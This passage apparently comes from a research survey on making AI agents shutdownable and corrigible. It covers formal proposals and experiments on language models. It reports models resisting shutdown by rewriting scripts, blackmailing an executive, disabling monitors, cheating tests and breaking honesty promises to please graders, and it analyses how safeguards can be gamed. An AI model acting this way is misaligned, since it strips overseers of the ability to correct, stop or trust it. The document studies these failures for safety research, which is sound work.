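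The 2024 agents learned a separate table entry for each situation, so they could not apply what they had learned to a new gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks and tested them in unfamiliar gridworlds. Agents collected coins of different values and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality, roughly what an agent would get by choosing the same run length 79 per cent of the time. Networks trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.

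The neutral agents were also more useful than the ordinary agents in the new gridworlds, by 11 per cent with one training algorithm and 17 per cent with another. The ordinary agents did better in the gridworlds used for training. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomising kept the neutral agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

They also trained language models on 2,048 written tasks. In a typical task, a model chooses between an early and a late shutdown and between better and worse work. In October 2026 the team found that the order of the options had partly caused its original results, and repeated the experiment with larger models and shuffled options. The revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that all four models scored at least 0.99 for usefulness and between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality on new tasks. After ordinary training, none scored above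 0.06 for neutrality.

A harder test measured whether the models would refuse to sacrifice quality to delay shutdown, a choice they had not practised. In one question, a legal summary will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, and early shutdown has a 65 per cent chance. The model can cut that chance to 25 per cent by writing a script to manage its running time, but the summary will then score only 1 if shutdown comes early and 7 if it comes late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse to write it. The table gives the share of answers in which the models sacrificed quality to influence shutdown, including on a second set of questions where doing so brought a smaller gain.

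| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training clearly had an effect that random noise does not fully explain. Noise could push a model's answers towards an even split but not past it, yet Qwen paid less than half the time when the gain was small. When paying would have lowered the expected score, the models still refused more than 90 per cent of the time.

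But a fully neutral agent would never pay, however large the gain. These models paid in about two thirds of cases or more on the main test, and more readily when the gain was larger. The clearest example is Gemma, which scored 0.76 for neutrality when it chose its run length directly but still paid 93 per cent of the time. Models that learn to randomise evidently do not automatically follow Thornley's extra principle, at least at this size. Developers could train for the principle directly, but the experiment did not test this.

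Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to instil than good values, because it is a simple property and developers can observe a run's length directly. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that making neutrality robust might be just as hard, which would make it a poor safeguard. They plan to compare how well neutrality and other conditions generalise.

### Requests as evidence, and the price of neutrality

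Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, yet drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent may want to keep running until someone asks it to shut down, and then want to stop because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. The off-switch game also depends on the agent treating the request as evidence.

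Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −10,000. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, continuing is worth about 9.9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 1 in 100, continuing is worth about −90. The first theorem still applies, but the agent now prefers shutdown and will help bring it about.

Thorstad adds that an agent that respects people's wishes will prefer not to interfere with the button after they ask it to stop, which violates the sixth assumption. Thorstad thinks Thornley's doubts about training this attitude matter only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop.

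One reply is that a request changes an agent's preference only if the agent cares about what it has learned. An agent that wants only paperclips may learn that people dislike its factory, but it learns nothing from this about how to make more paperclips. Thorstad again asks for a reason to expect such an agent, whereas Thornley offers neutrality as a safeguard in case developers build one by mistake.

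Tests of current models give some support to both sides. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models during computing tasks and let them check that each order to stop was genuine. The models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task. In recorded conversations with software developers, 61 per cent of these failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine, so knowing that an authorised person wants a shutdown does not always make a model comply. But the models complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled, which suggests that the reason for a request matters, as Thorstad would expect.

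Thorstad's other objection is that neutrality carries a high safety tax. Suppose the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 9. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 9. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 coins.

Its usefulness is still 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 9/9 = 1, the maximum. If the long run offered 999 coins, the neutral agent would average 500, and its usefulness would still be 1. Cullen and colleagues concede that the average number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They reject it as a measure because an agent could do well on it only by preferring the long run.

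Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, and overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies to a similar comparison that the dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no such preference between short and long runs. The agent is therefore not making a mistake by its own standards. But its user may well prefer the long run, so Thornley's reply does not remove the disadvantage to the user.

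A better answer is that the coin example describes training, where the agent directly chooses how long it runs. In real use, people would mostly make that choice, and a neutral agent would work well for however long they chose. They would still lose out when the agent ought to give something up to stay on, or avoid a risk because it might lead to a shutdown, as in the theft example. Ordinary accidents don't cause this problem, because Thornley counts only a shutdown signal as the end of a run, so a neutral robot still has a reason to wait for traffic before crossing a road.

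### The five requirements and successors

Measured against the five requirements of 2015, the design does best on the second and third, which were the hardest for earlier models.

| Requirement | Neutral agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down after a press | Assumed, because a run in the model ends with shutdown |
| 2. Does not prevent a press | Yes, if resisting is costly, but it may arrange resistance in advance if that is cheap |
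| 3. Does not cause a press | Yes, if causing one is costly, with the same exception |
| 4. Builds only stoppable successors | Not guaranteed |
| 5. Otherwise does the task | Yes for a given run length, but it will not pay to run longer |

The building-site example shows the gap in the fourth. If software that ignores shutdown commands is worth slightly more for every length of run, a neutral agent writes it, as the 2015 agent did. But a neutral agent has no correction term, so training it to dislike unstoppable software even slightly would change its choice. Developers would have to think of adding this dislike, because neutrality doesn't include it. In a reply to a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of its authors concedes that the design gives no guarantee about sub-agents.

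Thornley argues that the danger is smaller than it looks. The easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. To make a capable helper that is not neutral, it would have to retrain a copy, and would then face its own problem of controlling the result. The agent would also not spend resources on hiding what it was doing. This argument is reasonable for an agent working alone, but one with a budget could pay to use a model that another company had already trained.

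The agent might also rewrite its own preferences. Neutral agents violate independence, a standard principle of rational choice, because their preference between two gambles can reverse when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Someone could exploit this by offering a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. To protect itself, the agent might adopt new preferences, perhaps ones that favour resisting shutdown. Thornley expects this to be difficult and resource-intensive, and thinks a neutral agent would use the method that takes the fewest resources, which would probably be easy to see. As agents get better at modifying AI systems, however, they will need fewer resources to do this, and people may no longer notice the method that takes the fewest.

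## From 2023: putting safety goals above the task goal

Thornley's agents have no preference about how long they run, but that alone gives them no reason to be honest or keep people informed. Another group of designs adds goals such as honesty and keeping people informed, and ranks them above the task. In 2023, Carey and Everitt worked out what such goals would have to achieve to ensure that people are not worse off on average.

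### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, keeps its user vigilant (ready to ask for a shutdown whenever one is needed), and is cautious. An agent is cautious if the average value of shutting it down is never below zero, the paper's neutral level.

Grouping the possible situations by what the user can observe shows why this protects the user. Where continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant user asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent stops, so the user gets the value of stopping. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the user gets at least the value of stopping whether or not they ask. On average, then, the user gets at least the average value of stopping, which caution keeps at zero or above.

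Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a hospital's records and runs them badly. Leaving it on is worth −6 to the hospital, but switching it off would now be worth −10. A vigilant hospital has no reason to ask for a shutdown, so it loses 6 points even though the agent would have obeyed the request.

Each of the earlier designs fails at least one condition. The correction term of 2015 lets an agent build successors that cannot be stopped, so the agent may be unable to obey. Taylor's causal indifference fixes this but gives the agent no reason to keep its user vigilant. Both designs also need caution as an extra assumption. A robot that is unsure what people want may overrule them if its prior is wrong.

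Even an agent that meets all three conditions can manipulate people about matters other than shutdown if it does enough good to make up for it. For example, it might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward only among plans that meet all three conditions, but it requires the user's true utility function. Later designs use safety goals that designers might be able to specify without that function.

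### An agent that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down, which is easier to define than what is good for people. Designers make it hard for the agent to shut itself down and offer to help it do so in exchange for work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and open the safe once the agent has done enough. If the agent learns to hack, it can open the safe and switch itself off, so developing that dangerous ability leads to shutdown.

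Such an agent also has less reason than the enchanted broom to keep making sure it has succeeded, because it can no longer act once it has. It might still take precautions beforehand.

Soares and colleagues had rejected agents that want to be shut down, because such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. An agent asked to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until somebody switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail, since the designers can adjust the set-up and try again. The designers could also punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the agent's computing power until it is almost off and too weak to cause trouble. This would make misbehaving a worse way for the agent to get shut down than doing its task.

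This is a good reply for disturbing pictures. It is weaker for an agent whose first attempt to provoke people does lasting damage, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge related dangers. An agent with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with many people. An agent that regarded all its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure every copy was off.

Conitzer makes shutdown the agent's main goal and the task a secondary one. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner sandbox is weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability could escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. To detect unrestricted internet access, for instance, the designers could tell the agent about a public web page that triggers its shutdown when anyone visits it.

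If people restart the agent with a stronger inner sandbox each time it succeeds, the safeguard gradually disappears. Conitzer also imagines an agent that works well until people depend on it completely, and then finds a way to switch itself off.

These agents seek to be shut down, but they may not accept other corrections. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their agent may resist having its shutdown goal removed, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

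### A proof against single rewards

In July 2025, Nayebi proposed five ranked goals, after proving that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in a certain class of worlds. These worlds have three features:

1. The agent can switch itself off, after which it earns nothing.
2. It can tamper with its reward, so that every later step earns a fixed amount more than twice the largest normal reward.
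3. Some disasters earn a small positive reward, because the designers' reward is wrong about them.

Suppose a normal step earns at most 1 and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Honest work is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, switching off is worth 0, and tampering is worth more than 20. The agent therefore tampers whenever it can and prefers not to switch itself off. Nayebi then adds a large reward that the agent can reach only through a disaster, so the plan with the highest total reward includes the disaster.

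The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody asks the agent to shut down in this model, so the proof shows only that the agent will not shut down unprompted. The tampering result applies to agents that maximise whatever reward they will receive, but some agents that Everitt and colleagues studied judge tampering by their present goals and do not tamper with the reward.

Nayebi's alternative also combines its five goals into a single number, a weighted sum, so the same reasoning would apply to it in any world with such a tampering action. It does better in the off-switch game because it rewards different things and because that game has no such action.

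### Five goals and their weights

Nayebi uses the version of the off-switch game in which the agent and the person each see only part of the situation, and adds messages from the agent. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for approval. Its goals, in order of weight, are:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works.
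3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing a set of other measures that the designers choose.
5. The task: a value between −B and B.

Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and let c be the size of the smallest impact penalty that can occur. The weights have to decrease down the list and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

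With B = 1 and c = 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three. The table compares the worst way of waiting with the best way of acting without permission.

| Goal | Weight | Waits, but lies, has a high impact and does the task badly | Acts at once, but is otherwise perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 10 | +10 | −10 |
| Switch access | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 6 | −6 | +6 |
| Low impact | 5 | −5 | 0 |
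| Task | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | | −2 | −3 |

Even here, waiting scores one point higher than not waiting, and the other conditions make it better still to tell the truth and have a low impact. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, this agent waits no matter how confident it is or how poor people's judgment is. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the agent meets every requirement except the one about successors, which one round cannot test.

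The cap on the task's points is essential. If a task could be worth 25 points, an agent that acted at once could earn −10 + 6 + 25 = 21, while an honest agent that waited and was refused would get nothing for the task and earn only 16.

An agent that waits for approval can still harm people if its overseer approves bad actions. In another of Nayebi's examples, the overseer approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutting down is worth −1. The agent waits and tells the truth, but leaves people worse off than a shutdown would have. Nayebi therefore adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to prove that people do not lose on average.

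### When the goals are learned

Designers would have to train an agent to estimate most of these goals, so Nayebi also bounds the chance that it acts without permission, lies or has an avoidable impact. In one round, the bound is

ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where ε is the agent's planning error plus four times the error in its learned score. The Δs are the smallest amounts the agent gains by waiting, by telling the truth and by avoiding impact. For the weights in the table they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the bound is 3.2ε. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, even a perfect planner would need a learned score accurate to within about 0.0008, on a scale that runs from −29 to 17.

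Nayebi measures the planning error against the true goals, so a small error means the agent already performs nearly as well as possible on those goals, which is most of what training was meant to achieve.

Over many rounds the guarantee becomes much weaker. A rule-breaking act might bring gains later, so each safety margin has to outweigh anything the agent could gain in the future. This limits γ, the weight of a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 in the most favourable case. But raising the weight on low impact means raising the three weights above it too, and including them lowers the limit to 1/11. A reward three rounds away would then count for less than a thousandth of its value, so the agent could hardly run a long project. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards for more patient agents, but does not work out how this would affect the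 safety margins.

The bound also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each round. At γ = 1/11, the bound for ten rounds is more than two billion times the bound for one.

A patient agent would also have a familiar reason to avoid shutdown. The agent in the table earns 10 points each time it waits, but apparently none for waiting once it is off. With γ = 0.9 and a long future, those later points are worth about 90 now. It can lose at most 46 points in a single round, so it would gain by breaking every rule once if that kept people from ever switching it off.

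Nayebi handles successors by adding an action that creates new agents, which by definition inherit all five goals. This meets the requirement for agents created that way, but it does not cover an agent that writes ordinary software for heavy machinery or pays to use another company's model. An attacker could also overwrite the inherited goals, and Nayebi's undecidability proof shows that no general test can detect every case.

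The many-round model also includes a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (no human control). If the agent breaks no rules, Nayebi bounds the chance that the meter ever passes λ in T rounds by e^(−λ²/2T). With λ = 0.9 and T = 10, the bound is 96 per cent, so it rules out very little.

### Rewriting a goal so that the agent accepts changes

The designs above are mostly about stopping an agent. People may also want to give it a new goal, as Holtman's input terminal allowed. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to rewrite almost any goal so that the agent accepts such updates. The method, first released in October 2025, has three steps:

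1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that every action comes in two versions, one that refuses them and one that accepts them.
2. Predict how much each action would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. Reward the agent with that prediction, whichever version it chooses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. Pay this when it chooses, before the action has any effect, and make the agent care only about the present reward.

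In symbols, the reward for action a in state s is

Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

and the same without δ if it refuses them. Here Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal.

Suppose a robot is crossing a room to reach a target worth 10. On the direct route it has a 90 per cent chance of getting a shutdown order. It can first press a button that blocks the order, but the detour lowers the target's value to 9. With a bonus of 1, the choices are worth the following:

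| Choice | Original goal | Rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Block the order first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block the order first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The robot takes the direct route and accepts the order. It gains nothing by provoking an order, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives. The coin failure of 2015 also disappears, because an agent that plans as if it will refuse every order has no use for an arm that presses the button.

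Hudson proves that the rewritten goal does not reduce performance as long as no update arrives. But an agent that plans as if it will refuse every update will not prepare for one, so it shares the bureaucratic blindness of Holtman's agent. It also leaves the update channel alone only if blocking it has some downside for the agent. Designers also have to build a working way to refuse updates, at least for training, and this could be dangerous if the agent learned to use it at the wrong times.

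#### What the experiments showed

Hudson trained small neural networks in a gridworld with two shutdown signals, only one of which came through an official channel. In tests where only the official signal was active, agents with the rewritten goal accepted shutdown 92 per cent of the time, which is about as often as possible because the signal came only 90 per cent of the time on average. Ordinary agents accepted it 8 per cent of the time. Agents that could not refuse shutdown pressed the button that blocked the signal in about 80 per cent of tests, so forcing an agent to obey an order can teach it to block the order.

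In another gridworld, agents picked fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit. Agents with the rewritten goal accepted at least 95 per cent of updates. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only a prompt. The models had to cheat to pass some coding tests, and a monitor would stop them if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to act as though they would disable it, but not to do so, the figure fell to 1 per cent, though they still cheated in 92 per cent of cases. Since the prompt stated the desired behaviour outright, the drop mainly shows that the models followed an instruction.

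#### Successors

The basic method does not prevent an agent from building unstoppable successors. On the building site, an agent that assumes it will refuse all updates would still write the unstoppable software, because that version is worth slightly more.

Hudson's extension also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its successors. It subtracts a large penalty for any action on a list of actions that create agents without the same property. Hudson assumes that the designers already have this list, and suggests that for the near term it include any action that trains a neural network on a goal that resists updates. Such a list would not include the building-site software unless somebody thought to add it.

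### The claims against the five requirements

In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi calls the five ranked goals "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". Hudson claims that the basic method meets four of the requirements and says that the extension addresses the one about successors. Goldstein and Robinson do not claim to achieve corrigibility.

| Requirement | Agent that wants shutdown | Five ranked goals | Rewritten goal |
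|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down after a press | Yes | Yes, because the game's rules carry out the order | Yes, through official channels |
| 2. Does not prevent a press | Yes | Proved for one round | Yes, if preventing it is costly |
| 3. Does not cause a press | No | Proved for one round, given suitable measures of impact | Yes, if causing it is costly |
| 4. Builds only stoppable successors | Not guaranteed | By definition, for one way of creating them | Only if the designers' list is complete |
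| 5. Otherwise does the task | Only to earn its shutdown | Yes, if people approve each action | Yes |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to explain why a robot would choose to wait, whereas Nayebi defines waiting as valuable and rewards the agent for it. This is reasonable if designers can tell waiting from acting. In the game these are separate moves, but a real agent might ask permission to run a 10,000-line program that nobody can check. It would get the full reward for deferring, even though the person's approval would mean very little. An agent that asked about every small step would need the constant supervision that Carey and Everitt considered impractical.

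Truthfulness has a similar gap. The agent loses points for false statements, but Nayebi notes that a true message can leave out something crucial. Among true, low-impact messages, the agent picks the one that leads to the best task result given how people respond, so it may persuade them by choosing which facts to tell them. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy, but these would show little about whether an agent describes its own plans honestly.

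What counts as low impact depends on what the designers choose to measure, and the proofs do not require any particular choice. An agent loses no points for damaging something that no measure covers, however severe the damage. Nayebi's workshop version adds a measure of whether the agent's goals have stayed the same, and penalises the agent for getting people to change them. This protects the safety goals from tampering, but an agent that reported a mistake in its own goals could lose points when engineers corrected the mistake. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would ideally help with such corrections.

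The size of the errors may matter most. Nayebi's summary refers to goals learned to a small mean squared error, an average, but the proofs limit the largest error in any possible situation. Suppose a learned judge of truthfulness scores a million messages correctly except for one lie, which it scores as true. With a weight of 6, that mistake raises the lie's score by 12 points. The mean squared error is 144 divided by a million, or about 0.0001, but the largest error is 12. If the lie also helps with the task, an agent that searches all million messages for the highest score will always choose it.

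More data would make such exceptions rarer, but a more capable agent would also search more widely. Ranking the goals does not prevent the kind of reward hacking that Google DeepMind found in its debate experiments, because a false gain on a highly ranked goal can outweigh any real gain on the task.

Hudson's method is less vulnerable in one respect, because a program can check directly whether the agent chose to accept updates, so there is no learned judge to fool. But the agent still picks actions by their predicted value. If it overestimates the value of an action that happens to cut the update channel, it will take that action, and updates will no longer reach it even though it is still willing to accept them.

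## From 2025: whether language models behave as the toy models predict

The formal designs assume a goal that someone wrote down, but nobody can tell from a language model's code whether it will treat a shutdown as a loss. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a capable agent with a settled goal has a reason to make human overrides less likely, even if its goal is human welfare. An agent with that goal would not kill the people who can overrule it, but it could still gain by making sure they never do. Clark grants that the argument applies only to agents with settled goals, and that people disagree about how many trained systems have them.

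### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of the command would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it went on to answer later problems.

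Thorstad, who considers this the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that it should comply even if this interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent, but stating that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2 per cent.

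These rates depend on details of the test. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that in Palisade's first trials, o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. Chin also puts Grok 4's rate at about 90 per cent under a strengthened instruction, which conflicts with Thorstad's figures unless the two describe different versions of the test.

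The coffee robot would also resist, unless it gave enough weight to people's authority over the switch. For o3 and GPT-5, an instruction in the prompt was almost always enough to stop the resistance. No such instruction can change the coffee robot's behavior, because its designers fix its goal before the shift begins.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found evidence that the models had misunderstood what people wanted. According to Thorstad, when the researchers added to the strengthened instruction that the models only had to keep requesting problems in order to shut down, three leading models stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, which was that people were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

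A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more on learning this. However, Chin reports that Palisade's models did resist more when told that they would never run again. The results may differ because replacement by a better system sounds like a legitimate reason for shutdown, whereas the models told they would never run again were given no reason. Neither result fits a simple survival drive well, since a change of wording should not remove such a drive.

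Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude from Palisade's experiment that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake, the experiment was one study of one task, clearer instructions removed the behaviour, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety. The last point holds only for runs in which the prompt told the models to comply. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted about nine times out of ten.

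Other researchers have tested models in situations that give them a stronger incentive to resist. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models read fictional company emails revealing that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair. According to Chin, telling them not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not eliminate it. Anthropic later trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test.

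Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, ran a test in 2024 that came closer to the toy models because it varied how strongly a prompt pushed the model towards a goal. OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs with a strong push and in less than 1 per cent without one. This fits the prediction that single-minded pursuit of a goal encourages tampering, but it also shows that much of the behaviour came from the researchers' prompt.

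### Turning ordinary work into a shutdown test

Thorstad's complaint about a single task has had less force since October 2026, when Biyani and colleagues released ShutdownMod, which turns a record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. A program cuts the record off, inserts a request to stop and prompts a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone stopping, refuse or have the request's digital signature checked. It fails to comply if it ignores the request and carries on with the task.

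They used 50 records from each of three sources: bug-fixing tasks, command-line tasks, and real sessions between software developers and AI. Testing seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each record gave 63,000 tests. The wordings included a plain "stop now", a production emergency, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

In separate runs, the team removed the signature check, so that a model could not tell whether a request was genuine. They also hid fake shutdown requests, which the models were supposed to ignore, in the files and data that the models read. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

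| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

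Fable 5 looks fairly resistant to stopping in the second column, but it always stopped when it could check the request, and it almost never stopped for a fake one. This suggests wariness of impostors more than attachment to the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped readily for almost anyone, which would be a serious weakness in an agent that reads files from strangers. Toy models leave out this trade-off between obeying real requests and resisting fake ones, because in them the button is connected to the right people by assumption.

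Doubts about authority do not explain every failure. A second language model sorted the responses by the reason given. In 39 per cent of failures on the command-line tasks, the models said they suspected the request was not genuine. They put the task first in 22 per cent of failures on those tasks and 26 per cent on the developer sessions. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a deadline and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In more than half of the failures on the bug-fixing tasks, the models gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

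The timing of the failures is evidence about what kind of goal the models might have. The coffee robot earns a point per turn, so it has most to gain from staying on early in its shift and nothing to gain at the end. On the bug-fixing tasks, the failure rate instead rose from 0.3 per cent in the earliest part of the records to 1.2 per cent in the latest, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. In some of the late failures, the model explained that the work was nearly finished. A rising rate would make sense for an agent that is rewarded only on completion, because its chance of collecting the reward grows as it approaches the end. But on the command-line tasks, the rate peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end.

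ShutdownMod mainly tests the first of the five requirements, that an agent shuts down when told to. On the two benchmarks, nobody executed the commands the models proposed, and the models had no shutdown script to sabotage. Palisade's experiment comes closer to testing the second requirement, that an agent does not prevent a shutdown. Finishing one last edit after an order to stop is disobedient, but much less worrying than rewriting a shutdown script.

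### What a model learns from its grader

Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A model might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour in training as long as the grader rewards what users want, just as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level did in CoinRun.

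Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. The first copy learned that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer the opposite. The second learned the reverse. Neither style was better than the other: one choice was between single and double quotation marks. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

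logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)).

R₁ is how often the first copy used the style it believed the grader preferred. R₂ is how often the second copy used that style when it believed the grader disliked it. A positive result means that the model follows what it believes are the grader's preferences.

Each part of this design rules out another explanation. If the documents had covered only the grader, a model might have assumed that users liked the same style as the grader and used it to please them. If the researchers had put the preferences in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in one example. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

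Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability, with no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 programming tests, rose during the run. Its preferences between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

In a further test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

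| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, whereas learning that it rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. An overseer who saw only the 9 per cent figure would probably have concluded that the model was fairly honest. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also increased the average shift towards the grader's preference, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

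The models were unfinished versions of o3, the tasks were mostly programming, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The study was a course project on one model, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

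Outside these controlled experiments, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's investigators reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Why training might spread the habit

A model can earn high rewards without ever representing reward, so something has to explain why reasoning about the grader would spread. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of the process. Some fraction p of a model's attempts involve thinking about how to earn reward, and these score a on average. The other attempts rely on ordinary skill at the task and score b. The average reward is

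p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If training follows the slope of this average, then on the log-odds scale, the push towards more reasoning about reward is p(1 − p)(a − b), and the push towards better ordinary skill is (1 − p)b(1 − b).

Suppose that 1 per cent of attempts involve reasoning about reward, and that they score 0.6 while the rest score 0.4. The push toward such reasoning is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002, and the push toward ordinary skill is about 0.24. Ordinary skill therefore improves more than a hundred times as fast, and the advantage of reasoning about reward disappears before the habit can spread.

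Now suppose that training includes 100 kinds of task, and that reasoning about reward carries over between all of them while ordinary skills do not. Every task reinforces the same habit, so the first push grows to about 0.2 while the second stays at 0.24 for each task, and reward-seeking has a real chance of becoming dominant. If only one attempt in a thousand involved such reasoning at the start, it would take about a thousand kinds of task to produce the same push. The post's main hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that the rarer the habit is at first, the more varied the training must be to produce it.

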